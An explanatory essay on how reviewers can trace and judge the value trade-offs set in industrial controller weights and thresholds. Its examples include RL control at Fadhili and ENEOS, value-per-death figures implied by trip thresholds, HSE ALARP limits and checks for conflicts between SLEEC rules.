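Many of the settings on the list will turn out to be purely technical. To find out which, the reviewer runs the controller through a fixed set of situations, including some difficult ones, then changes one setting and runs the same situations again. The reviewer should record the outcome separately for each group, such as operators, neighbours, customers and the company. For example, a new setting on a grid controller might cut the total hours without power by 10 per cent because most districts lose power less often, even though one district loses it far more often.

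If no plausible value of the setting leaves any group noticeably better or worse off, the reviewer can provisionally treat the setting as technical. This is provisional because settings interact. A loose pressure limit, for example, may make no difference until someone raises the weight on output, so the reviewer should also change the most suspicious settings in pairs.

This step takes more work with learned controllers. A weight affects the controller during training, so engineers can't test a new weight by editing the finished controller and have to train a new one. Two training runs with identical weights may also produce somewhat different controllers. Engineers should therefore train several at each setting and check that controllers differ more between settings than between runs at the same setting. Thresholds and limits outside the trained network are easier to test because engineers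 can change them directly.

### Steps 3 and 4: who settled the choice

The law often settles only part of a choice. For example, a legal maximum for an emission doesn't determine how close to it the plant should run. The reviewer should separate what the law settled from what it left open, and find out who decided the open part. The same applies to a requirement to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), since the law leaves the dutyholder to weigh the risk against the money, time and effort needed to reduce it.

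Company policy settles a choice only if it addresses the actual trade-off. A policy of "safety first" does not determine how many needless stops to accept for each danger detected. Everything else belongs in the last group, including any supplier default that nobody at the dutyholder has examined.

In step 4, the reviewer should name both the person who typed the number and the person with the authority to choose it, since they are often different people. A department name such as "Engineering" is not enough. It also helps to ask whether those people knew they were making a trade-off, and whether the people who bear the risk had any say. If the reviewer can't find a name, someone with authority has to make the choice now. The answers go into a value register, which records each choice with its reasons and owner.

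### Tracing a number back to a value

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel developed a values hierarchy that helps with steps 3 and 4. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) describes its three levels. Values such as safety or fairness are at the top. Norms are in the middle and state what respecting a value means in a particular context. Design requirements that an engineer can build and test are at the bottom.

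Designers of a new system can work downwards from a value. They first have to decide what the value means, and different meanings lead to different designs. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control over one's data, the app can collect more but must let users decide who sees it. In a plant, the controller may offset one bad hour with many clean ones if "safe for the neighbours" means a low average exposure to fumes over a year, but not if it means that exposure may not exceed a certain level in any hour.

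A reviewer of an existing design works upwards from each requirement to the value behind it by asking why engineers included it. This can reconstruct values that nobody stated at the time, but people can also justify almost any number after the fact by citing a respectable value. One check is to ask whether a different number would serve the stated value as well or better. If an engineer says that a limit of 180 degrees is for safety, but 170 would be safer, then something else, probably output, explains why the limit isn't 170.

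Van de Poel also lists four ways to handle conflicting values. Designers can put them on a common scale and optimise, set a minimum for each, reinterpret them until they no longer conflict, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. A weighted sum is an example of the first approach, and a set of fixed limits of the second. The form of the objective function is therefore also a choice. A reviewer who examines only the weights has accepted that more of one value can make up for less of another.

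In the Oosterschelde, a tidal inlet in the Netherlands, a new design resolved a conflict between values. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, a report on one of van de Poel's lectures, recounts that the original plan was to dam the inlet to protect the land from flooding. Fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental organisations objected that this would destroy the saltwater ecosystem, so engineers designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather. A hierarchy with flood protection as its only value would have led to the dam. Van de Poel recommends including indirect stakeholders, the people a technology affects even though they never use it. Most people whom an industrial controller can harm are indirect stakeholders.

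### What BS 8611 adds

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, starts from harms rather than values. It defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given the frequency and severity of exposure to the hazard (Winfield and Winkle, *RoboTed*, 2020). The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The hazards include deception, loss of trust and loss of employment.

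Designers treat these hazards much as they treat safety hazards. They identify what could cause harm, judge whether the risk is acceptable, and decide how to reduce it. Winfield and Winkle try this on an imaginary robot teddy bear that lets parents watch and talk to a child remotely. They judge that parents are at high risk of relying too much on this function, and conclude that the designers should probably remove it. The method has since been used on real machines. *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, combines it with a second tool, the ethics canvas.

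The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), covers industrial robots among others, and BSI says its revised hazard table should make ethical risks easier to identify. But it is still a guide to robots, and Menon and Rainer find little in it about how to apply the hazards to other safety-critical fields. Misplaced trust, lost jobs and environmental damage are listed hazards that also apply to a controller in a gas plant, but addiction hardly does. Winfield and Winkle also found hazards that the 2016 list omitted, such as a lack of data logs for investigating accidents.

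A reviewer can use the list to spot a possible harm, and the team can rate the risk as high, medium or low, but the rating doesn't show what the design gains by accepting that harm. The reviewer still needs step 2 to find that out.

Guide words can help a team find hazards that are not on any list. The technique comes from HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, in which safety engineers apply words such as "more", "late" or "opposite" to each part of a process and ask what would follow. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to ethical hazards by asking what would happen if a function differed in each of these ways from what the user expects. The team tried it on a home-assistance robot that offers to set up a video call when it detects that the user may be lonely. Applying "more", they imagined users who begin to doubt their own feelings because of the robot's prompts,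 a hazard that BS 8611 does not list. The five participants also wrote the paper, and they ran out of time for many combinations of guide word and function, so the trial shows only that the technique can produce new ideas. The technique should suit process plants, because many of their engineers already know HAZOP.

According to ANR's *Ethical risks management in Industry 4.0*, a French project is developing software to identify ethical risks in factory operation. Its industrial partner is the bearing manufacturer NTN Europe. The project started in March 2024 and is due to last 42 months.

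### The agents at Fadhili

Raw natural gas can contain carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is toxic. An acid gas removal unit passes the gas through a solution of amine, a chemical that absorbs both. Steam then heats the solution to drive them out so that the plant can reuse the amine.

Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, announced in October 2025 that several coordinated AI agents were controlling this process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The agents use FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. It introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. In the first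 results, the process used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, was more stable, and needed far less manual intervention. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* gives the same figures and describes a detailed evaluation as still under way.

Neither account includes the reward function or any figures for hydrogen sulphide. A reviewer would need both to tell whether anyone is worse off, because the savings alone do not show this. Refining India (2026) describes the trade-off in a refinery unit with similar chemistry. A higher flow of amine removes more hydrogen sulphide but also absorbs more carbon dioxide than necessary, which raises energy use and operating costs.

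Some of the design's logic is public. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa explains that the reward in FKDPP includes a punishment for moving away from the desired outcome. He says the agent cannot cross the boundaries, but the punishment he describes is a number that grows as the agent strays. Unless something outside the agent also enforces the limit, a penalty like this only discourages the agent from crossing it.

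An invented reward function shows why the difference matters:

$$r = -(\text{cost of steam, amine and power}) - w \times (\text{hydrogen sulphide above the limit})$$

Suppose that a lower steam flow saves 30 points an hour but leaves the gas 2 parts per million (ppm) over the limit. If the weight *w* is 10, the penalty is 20 points and training favours breaching the limit. If *w* is 20, the penalty is 40 points and training favours obeying it. The lower weight would benefit Aramco and anyone affected by the fuel the plant burns to make steam, but customers would receive dirtier gas. If the plant flared gas that failed its specification, workers and neighbours would breathe some of the sulphur dioxide.

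The agents might also save steam without ever breaching the limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the limit is 4 ppm and that manual control lets the level swing by 2 ppm either way. Operators then have to aim for 2 ppm. A steadier controller that swings by only 0.5 ppm can aim for 3.5 ppm. The gas would still stay within the limit, but it would contain 75 per cent more hydrogen sulphide on average. Someone has to decide whether to use the steadier control for cheaper operation or cleaner gas. Fadhili's savings may come entirely from eliminating waste, with no more hydrogen sulphide than before. Simulation with several values of *w* would help to settle this, and retraining the agents should be feasible because FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials.

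In step 3, law or a sales contract would normally fix the limit on hydrogen sulphide, while company policy would determine how far below that limit the plant runs. The discount factor and the order in which sections of the unit get steam during a shortage are the most likely to have been set without anyone deciding them. Outsiders cannot do step 4 because Yokogawa's announcement does not name who chose the weights.

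### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

More information is public about an earlier use of FKDPP, at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The AI first ran the column in early 2022, for 35 days without a break. Yokogawa (2023) reported its formal adoption in March 2023, the first time any plant had adopted reinforcement learning for direct control.

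| | Fadhili | ENEOS Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Efficient removal of acid gas | Steady level, product quality, use of waste heat, less work for operators |
| Human review before direct control | Yokogawa evaluated the agents; duration not public | For six months, operators reviewed the AI's suggestions and entered the accepted ones by hand |
| Safeguards | Safety functions of the existing control system | Rule-based limits, existing alarms and interlocks, operators can stop the AI |
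| Savings | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power | 40% of the steam previously used to maintain the level |
| Reward function | Not public | Not public |

Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, called the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning when ENEOS adopted the system. The weights at ENEOS are as private as those at Fadhili, but at ENEOS a reviewer can reconstruct part of the hierarchy of aims. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that the AI keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target and that they would like to reach 2 per cent. A steady level protects the quality of the butadiene, and the staff add that a narrower band would further reduce the operators' workload. The staff are also identifiable, so a reviewer can ask them about the aims.

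The ethical stakes in choosing the weights also seem lower. If the AI gives too much weight to saving steam, the likely result is poor-quality butadiene, and the company that saved the steam bears the loss. Separate limits and interlocks deal with the more dangerous failures. At Fadhili, a similar error could affect people outside the company.

Staff could stop the AI at any time and return to conventional control, and they gave this as a reason for not worrying. Yet during the 35-day run, operators phoned a member of the team several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually in those 840 hours. This is good evidence that the AI worked, but not that the operators felt free to intervene. A reviewer should ask what the operators were told and whether they would need to ask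 again in an emergency.

Since then, operators have grown comfortable with the AI, and one member of staff rated it 100 per cent reliable. This confidence has some basis, because the AI has now run for more than four years without model-related problems. Under BS 8611, a reviewer would still examine whether the trust is misplaced, especially if operators lose the skill to take over because they no longer adjust the valves every 15 minutes.

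### How the search fails

Buyers may not examine a supplier's default settings. ENEOS and Yokogawa held weekly meetings about their column, but a plant that buys the same kind of function as part of a package may never discuss what the function should aim for. This is becoming more likely now that Yokogawa sells a version of its main control system with AI functions as standard, available since 19 November 2026 (Yokogawa's announcement of CENTUM R7.02, 2026, in Japanese). Gopalakrishnan describes the punishments as coded into the technology, so a buyer may not see them without asking. The purchase contract is a good place to require a list of every default that affects an objective, a limit or the fallback when something goes wrong.

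The simulator can leave out an affected group. In the FKDPP process that Refining India (2025) describes, engineers start from two years of process history. Those two years may contain no serious upset, and process data normally come from instruments inside the plant. If the simulator has no variable for smoke reaching a nearby village, no setting will appear to affect the villagers in step 2, and a reviewer could mistake this for a finding that they are safe. The reviewer should therefore list the affected groups before opening the simulator, and mark any group without a variable as untested.

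A choice can also be classified as tuning, where nobody outside the control team will look for it. Suppliers present balancing aims as a technical achievement. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, lists handling conflicting targets, such as quality and energy savings, among FKDPP's strengths. Trentesaux and Caillaud report that engineers are often reluctant to consider ethics because they think safety studies are enough or that ethics is not their problem. An engineer with this view would have no reason to flag a changed weight.

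Changes between versions can make value judgements harder to trace. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa stressed that the same AI model could stay in use at ENEOS after a maintenance shutdown, but it later described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022 after a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, and the change may have been harmless. But "the same model" could mean the same network, the same reward function or only the same product, so a reviewer needs the weights for each version to tell whether the balance of aims has changed.

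## Working out what a threshold or weight implies

After finding a trip threshold and the person responsible for it, a reviewer works out how much harm the company accepts for each needless stop it avoids. The argument from inductive risk shows that every threshold strikes some balance between the two. A reviewer can quantify that balance with two rough estimates.

### The trip rule

Suppose a controller estimates the probability *p* that a danger is real, and can either stop the plant or let it run. Either choice can turn out wrong:

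- If it stops the plant and there was no danger, the company bears the cost of a needless shutdown, *C*.
- If it lets the plant run and the danger was real, people suffer a loss that a shutdown would have avoided. *L* is that loss, minus whatever the shutdown itself would have cost.

Stopping is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Running on is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pL*. The controller should therefore stop when

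$$pL > (1-p)\,C \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If a missed danger and a needless stop are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. For Jeffrey's skater, if a soaking is five times as bad as the skating is good, the threshold is one in six.

### Running the rule backwards

Companies seldom start from *L*. Engineers choose a threshold, often for practical reasons, and a value of *L* follows from it:

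$$L = C \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

In an invented example, a safety trip shuts down a plant when it detects a gas leak. A needless shutdown costs £200,000. If the plant keeps running during a real leak, there is a 20 per cent chance that the gas ignites and kills the ten people nearby, so the expected number of deaths is two. The example leaves out all other losses for now.

| Threshold | Implied *L* | Implied value per death |
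|---|---|---|
| 1% | £200,000 × 99 = £19.8 million | £9.9 million |
| 10% | £200,000 × 9 = £1.8 million | £0.9 million |

In the first row, when the estimate is exactly 1 per cent, stopping has a 99 per cent chance of being needless, so its expected cost is £198,000. Stopping also prevents an expected 0.02 deaths, which is 1 per cent of two. Dividing £198,000 by 0.02 gives £9.9 million per death prevented.

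These figures apply only at the threshold. When the estimate is 40 per cent, the plant stops under either setting, at a cost of only £150,000 for each expected death prevented. The implied value is therefore the most the company will pay to prevent one expected death, and its average spending per death prevented will be lower.

The calculation also assumes that the controller's estimates are accurate. If leaks are real in 20 per cent of the cases the controller rates at 10 per cent, the implied value falls from £0.9 million to £0.4 million. Before trusting the result, the reviewer should compare the controller's past estimates with what happened.

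A learned controller may have no explicit threshold, in which case a reviewer would have to infer one from what the controller does. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, finds that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour.

### What the sum leaves out

Anything missing from *L* makes the implied value of a death look too high. Suppose the explosion would also destroy £1 million of equipment. The gas ignites in one real leak in five, so the equipment adds £0.2 million to the expected loss. The 10 per cent threshold then leaves £1.6 million for the two deaths, or £0.8 million each. A company that leaves out injuries or pollution will likewise seem to value lives more than it does.

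Anything missing from *C* makes the implied value look too low. The most important omission may be the danger of restarting the plant. Suppose that a needless stop has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone during the restart. At the 1 per cent threshold, stopping prevents 0.02 expected deaths but causes 0.0099, a net reduction of 0.0101. Dividing £198,000 by this smaller reduction raises the implied value to £19.6 million. If the restart risk were slightly above 2 per cent, stopping at this threshold would, on average, kill more people than it saved, and no value of life could justify it.

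Railways have a similar problem in bad weather. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, explains that slowing trains makes derailment less likely but also causes delays, crowded stations and frustrated passengers, which lead to more accidents and more assaults on staff. Its interactive model includes cases in which a speed restriction increases the total risk.

The rule also assumes that the controller has only two options. If it can reduce the pressure or wait ten seconds for a second detector, the reviewer should compare each of these with stopping.

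### Doing the same with a weight

A reviewer can convert a weight in the same way, given an estimate of how the penalised quantity affects people. Suppose an objective function in pounds adds £5 for every hour that a toxic gas in a workshop is 1 part per million (ppm) over its target, and that one death among the staff is expected for every million such hours. The weight then implies £5 million per death. Cutting the weight to 50 pence would imply £0.5 million per death.

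Many controllers penalise the square of a deviation, so the implied value depends on the deviation's size. With the same £5 weight, 1 ppm over the target costs £5 an hour and 2 ppm costs £20, so the second ppm costs three times as much as the first. If harm is proportional to the gas concentration, the implied value of a death is £5 million over the first ppm and £15 million over the second. This difference may be unintended, because engineers often use squares for mathematical convenience.

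The discount factor, which sets how much future effects count, also has a public benchmark. HSE tells its inspectors to discount future health and safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5 per cent a year. A controller that acts once a minute would need a discount factor of about 0.99999997 to match that rate. A factor of 0.99 discounts future effects so much faster that slow harms such as corrosion need a separate limit or penalty.

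### The value of preventing a fatality

To interpret an implied value of £0.9 million or £9.9 million, the reviewer needs something to compare it with, such as the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) used by British public bodies. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains that a VPF of £1 million means an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000. A hundred thousand such people would together pay £1 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. Researchers usually estimate the VPF by asking people in surveys what they would pay for a small reduction in risk.

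In 2001 HSE used a VPF of about £1 million, which it took from the transport department's appraisals of road safety. It doubled the figure for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to prevent them. The current transport values are in the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), which the department last updated in November 2026. RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* record that the rail industry also revised its VPF during 2025–26.

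*Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #1* (Little and MacLennan, 2026) gives a total cost of £2,419,420 for a death at work, in 2025/26 prices, using HSE's estimates. About £1.78 million of this is the human cost, £0.48 million is lost production and costs to the employer, and £0.16 million falls on the public sector.

The 10 per cent threshold implies a value per death of only 37 per cent of that total, and the 1 per cent threshold implies about four times the total. A company that valued each death at £2,419,420 would set its gas-leak trip at about 4 per cent. A company with a 10 per cent threshold is therefore refusing to prevent deaths at a price that a public body would normally consider good value, unless it can identify a cost that the calculation leaves out.

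### Gross disproportion

British law requires companies to go beyond the point where the costs of a safety measure equal its benefits. Lowering a threshold is a safety measure, and its cost is the cost of the extra needless stops, so the ALARP test applies to it. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a company may decline the measure as grossly disproportionate only if the cost divided by the benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor", which should be larger for greater risks.

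The idea that cost should count for less as the risk grows comes from the 1949 Edwards judgment. HSE has no formula for how much less, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Applied to the gas-leak trip, with £2,419,420 as the value of each death, they give quite different thresholds:

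| Disproportion factor | Where HSE's inspectors use it | Most the company must pay per death prevented | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break-even, for comparison | £2.4 million | 4.0% |
| 2 | Low risks to the public | £4.8 million | 2.0% |
| 3 | Workers (upper figure) | £7.3 million | 1.4% |
| 10 | High risks to the public | £24.2 million | 0.4% |

A 1 per cent threshold would pass if only workers were at risk. If the leak could reach a housing estate where the risk was already high, the company would probably have to lower it.

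Other organisations' factors vary even more. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for the rail regulator and Network Rail, lists a factor of 3 for two kinds of British railway, 3 to 8 for a Canadian railway, and 1 to 100 for an energy company. Network Rail appeared to have no clear view of the right factor, except for level crossings.

Arup also found two ways of calculating the ratio. Network Rail's level crossing tool added any savings from a measure to its safety benefits, whereas RSSB's guidance subtracts them from its cost. Suppose a measure costs £10 million, saves £6 million in maintenance and has safety benefits worth £1 million. The first method gives 10 ÷ 7, or about 1.4, and the second gives 4 ÷ 1, or 4. If the factor is 3, the railway must adopt the measure under the first method but may decline it under the second. Network Rail has since developed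 a tool closer to RSSB's guidance.

Railways use these calculations to make decisions. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) reports that Network Rail has applied the new tool to three recommendations from accident investigators. Network Rail decided to improve its management of trackside vegetation, as two of the recommendations proposed. It decided against modifying older train-protection equipment after a collision near Salisbury, partly because the change would not have dealt with the poor wheel grip that investigators had identified.

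HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument in an ALARP decision, or as a reason to fall below established good practice. If the recognised practice for a type of plant is to trip at a lower gas reading, the company can't use the sums above to justify a higher one.

### Limits on each person's risk

HSE's 2001 document also gives limits on the risk to any one person, whatever the cost of meeting them:

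| Annual risk of death | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers, except fairly exceptional groups |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Guideline below which a risk is "broadly acceptable" to either group |

The figure for workers comes from HSE's earlier work on nuclear power stations. According to HSE, the upper limits were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, and reflect international agreements. HSE set the public's limit at a tenth of the workers' limit as a matter of judgement. It compared the lowest figure, one in a million, with the annual risk of death in ordinary life, which averages about 1 in 100 over a lifetime, and concluded that one in a million adds very little.

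HSE describes these as guidelines to be applied with common sense, and says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438. A company therefore shows little by pointing out that its workers' risk of death is below 1 in 1,000.

A person's annual risk depends on how often doubtful readings occur as well as on the threshold. Suppose the gas plant gets one reading every two years that indicates a 5 per cent chance of a real leak, and 20 workers share the danger equally. With a 10 per cent threshold, the plant keeps running each time. This causes 0.5 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.05 expected deaths a year, or an annual risk of 1 in 400 for each worker, which is far above the limit. With a 1 per cent threshold, the plant stops each time. The implied value per death would be the same if such readings came once a century,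 so a reviewer has to check that value and the annual risk separately.

HSE proposes that a major industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. This limit comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. After Parliament had discussed the risks and the companies had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

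### Equal totals, unequal shares

If ten workers each have a 1 in 1,000 risk of being killed in a year, the expected number of deaths is 0.01. If 10,000 residents each have a risk of 1 in a million, the expected number is also 0.01. A controller that only minimises expected deaths ranks the two situations equally.

Over a 40-year career, each worker would have about a 1 in 25 chance of being killed, compared with 1 in 25,000 for each resident over the same period. The workers' risk is at HSE's upper limit, and the residents' risk is at the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. However, the workers are paid and trained, and may have accepted the risk, while the residents may gain nothing from the plant.

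A reviewer needs to know the largest plausible accident as well as the total risk and the highest individual risk. The residents' risk could come from many possible accidents that would each kill one person, or from a 1 in 5,000 chance of a single explosion that would kill 50 of the 10,000 residents. Both give each resident a risk of one in a million and a total of 0.01 expected deaths. But the explosion is right at HSE's limit for major accidents. HSE has this limit because it believes society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

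### Weighted sums, priority orders and hard limits

Designers have three common ways of building such comparisons into a controller. Suppose it must choose between two invented operating plans:

| | Who is at risk | Annual risk to each | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 workers | 1 in 500 | 0.02 |
| Plan B | 10,000 residents | 3 in a million | 0.03 |

If the weighted sum counts every death equally, the controller chooses Plan A because its total is lower. The sum takes account of the number of deaths and lets the designer compare unlike things, but it doesn't limit what one person may have to bear. HSE makes the same criticism of decisions based only on costs and benefits. The designer can give some people's deaths more weight, but then has to defend the difference. Arup's review describes an Irish railway that multiplies its VPF by 3 when the railway has the main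 duty of care, by 1 when it shares that duty with the victim, and by 0.5 when the victim was acting illegally. Preventing a passenger's death can therefore count six times as much as preventing a trespasser's. The railway has recorded these weights, though some people will think they reflect responsibility fairly and others will find them shocking.

With a fixed order of priority, the controller satisfies the first aim as far as possible and uses the next only to break ties. If residents come before workers, it chooses Plan A, even if Plan A would give each worker a 1 in 10 chance of death and lower each resident's risk by only 1 in a billion. Likewise, "safety before output", taken literally, would keep most hazardous plants from ever starting, since not running is nearly always slightly safer. An order of priority is easy to explain, however, and works reasonably well where the only decision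 is what order to go in, as when a grid company decides which circuits to disconnect last.

With a hard limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for residents, the controller has to reject Plan A and choose Plan B, even though Plan B causes more deaths on average. The limit protects the few from being sacrificed for the many, but it ignores how many people are exposed. If Plan B exposed a million residents to the same 3 in a million risk, it would cause three expected deaths a year and still comply. The limit also gives no reason to reduce a risk that is just inside it, and no guidance when every option breaks it. HSE adds that such rules tend to push people towards worst-case assumptions, so that they overestimate risks and spend too much on reducing them.

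HSE's framework combines two of these approaches. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Below that limit, companies weigh costs against benefits, with a deliberate bias towards safety. A designer can copy this by giving the controller hard limits and a weighted sum to use within them. It is easy to forget that the controller also needs a rule for emergencies in which no option meets the limits.

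The harder problem is that the limits apply to a person's risk over a year, while a controller decides from minute to minute. Radiation protection has solved this for one hazard. According to guidance from the University of Glasgow, the legal limit for radiation workers, 20 millisieverts a year, is derived from the annual risk of 1 in 1,000. A worker's dose can be added up over the year and compared with the limit. No instrument measures a worker's accumulated risk of explosion, so engineers have to translate the limit into something the controller can count, such as the hours a plant may run with a gas detector out of service.

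### The objection to putting a price on lives

Some people will find the exercise offensive. They may think that a life has no price, or that a company has no right to expose someone to serious danger because the alternative is expensive. HSE acknowledges that some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable whatever the costs and benefits.

Others object that the figures are falsely precise. Little and MacLennan, who defend putting a money value on safety, warn that it can give a misleading impression of certainty when evidence is limited or the people affected had no part in defining what matters. The gas-leak example shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Suppose a needless shutdown might cost between £100,000 and £400,000, and a missed leak might kill between one and four people on average. The 1 per cent threshold then implies a value of between £2.5 million and £39.6 million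 per death, and the 10 per cent threshold between £0.2 million and £3.6 million.

A wide range can still be useful. The 1 per cent threshold implies a value at or above the £2.4 million benchmark throughout its range. The value implied by the 10 per cent threshold may be above or below the benchmark, so the company would need better estimates to defend that setting. HSE expects dutyholders to vary their assumptions in this way, especially when arguing that a further safety measure is not reasonably practicable. When evidence is weak, Little and MacLennan similarly recommend working out how much benefit a measure would need to justify its cost, then asking whether that much is plausible. A £10,000 grant to make it safer for pilots to board ships would need to prevent 0.004 deaths or 0.75 injuries to justify its cost.

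The usual reply to the moral objection is that the setting implies a price anyway. With any threshold above zero, the plant will sometimes run when there is some chance of a leak. Refusing to do the calculation doesn't change what the controller does, and only makes the setting harder for workers and neighbours to challenge. A threshold of zero wouldn't avoid the problem, because the plant would stop constantly and each restart has its own dangers. This reply seems right as an argument for doing the calculation.

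The implied price is the value the company would be placing on a death if someone had chosen the threshold purely by weighing these costs against these deaths. It does not show that the company values a death at that figure. An engineer may have copied the threshold from a standard, or chosen it because a lower one caused so many false alarms that operators stopped responding to them. The implied price is a good reason to ask for an explanation, but it is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

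The reply also doesn't answer someone who objects to the way a risk is imposed. If neighbours never agreed to live with the danger and get nothing in return, raising the implied value of their lives from £0.9 million to £9.9 million makes them safer but doesn't address that complaint. Hard limits on individual risk address part of it, and giving the neighbours a say in the setting may address more.

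The benchmark is also less suitable for an emergency than for planning. A VPF measures what people will pay to avoid very small risks, and HSE warns against confusing it with the value that society or a court might put on a real person's life. When the gas controller's estimate is just under 10 per cent, each of the ten people nearby has nearly a 2 per cent chance of being killed within minutes, about 2,000 times the risk in HSE's example. At £2,419,420 per death, that risk is valued at about £48,000 per person, and many people would surely refuse to take it for that sum. The VPF is easier to defend when a company chooses the threshold in advance and doubtful readings are so rare that each worker's risk over the year stays small.

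## Fixing the choice in advance or leaving it to the running system

A company that chooses a threshold in advance can work out what it implies and discuss it with the people at risk. But the threshold has to suit every situation the system meets, including some that nobody imagined. Researchers have proposed three designs that leave different amounts of the decision to the running system. One fixes rules beforehand, another adds simulations of what would happen next, and the newest would let the people affected negotiate through the system, within legal limits.

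In *Decision-Making in Future Industrial Systems*, Berrah and Trentesaux describe two views of ethics that these designs reflect. Ethics can be a fixed set of non-negotiable conditions that a system must meet throughout its life, or a performance measure that a company tracks and tries to improve. For example, a railway could forbid its controller to stop a burning train in a tunnel, or it could have the controller minimize expected deaths. The ban and the measure have much the same strengths and weaknesses as hard limits and weighted sums, respectively, and a system can likewise use both.

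### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". A SLEEC rule names an event, the required response and any exceptions, in language plain enough for lawyers, ethicists and users to read. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example from a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In ordinary English, the rule is:

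> If someone is lying on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes. If the person does not agree to this, make no call for 4 minutes.

The exception is there to respect the person's autonomy. A robot cannot measure autonomy, so the rule uses the person's agreement as a stand-in. Choosing a stand-in is a value judgement, like the step from a value to a norm in van de Poel's hierarchy.

The order of a rule's exceptions can also be an ethical choice. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for a robot that guides diabetes patients through rehabilitation exercises. If a patient does too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already done so, it asks the patient what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When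 several exceptions apply, the last one on the list takes priority. If the last two were swapped, the robot would ask an injured patient it had already encouraged what they would like to do, instead of alerting a nurse.

### How software finds conflicts between rules

The home robot has another rule, which requires it to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. The two rules seem unrelated until the user falls, refuses help, and then the alarm sounds. Suppose the fall and the refusal happen at minute 0, so that the robot may not call until minute 4. If the alarm sounds at minute *t*, the robot must call between *t* and *t* + 2. It has no permitted moment to do so if

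$$t + 2 \le 4, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad t \le 2$$

An alarm in the first two minutes therefore forces the robot to break one of the rules.

Software can search for such cases. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) present a method that compares rules two at a time. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) translate the whole set into logical formulas and give them to a program that looks for a sequence of events that satisfies them all. To find a conflict, the program searches for a situation in which the system has broken no rule so far, but one rule now requires an action that others forbid for the whole time allowed for it. It then displays the situation and highlights the conflicting clauses.

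The same program can look for gaps in the rules. The team specifies something the system must never do, and the program searches for a way to do it while obeying every rule. The team can also specify something the system must be able to do and check that the rules permit it. Calinescu and colleagues used this method to find a serious flaw in the rule about falls. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the robot would treat them as having refused help.

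They fixed both problems. The robot now respects a refusal only if the person is responsive, and it refrains from calling for 1 minute instead of 4. The first fix requires the robot to ask whether the person is all right and detect an answer. Somebody therefore has to decide how long the robot waits for a reply and how faint that reply can be and still count. These new thresholds can cause false alarms and missed dangers too.

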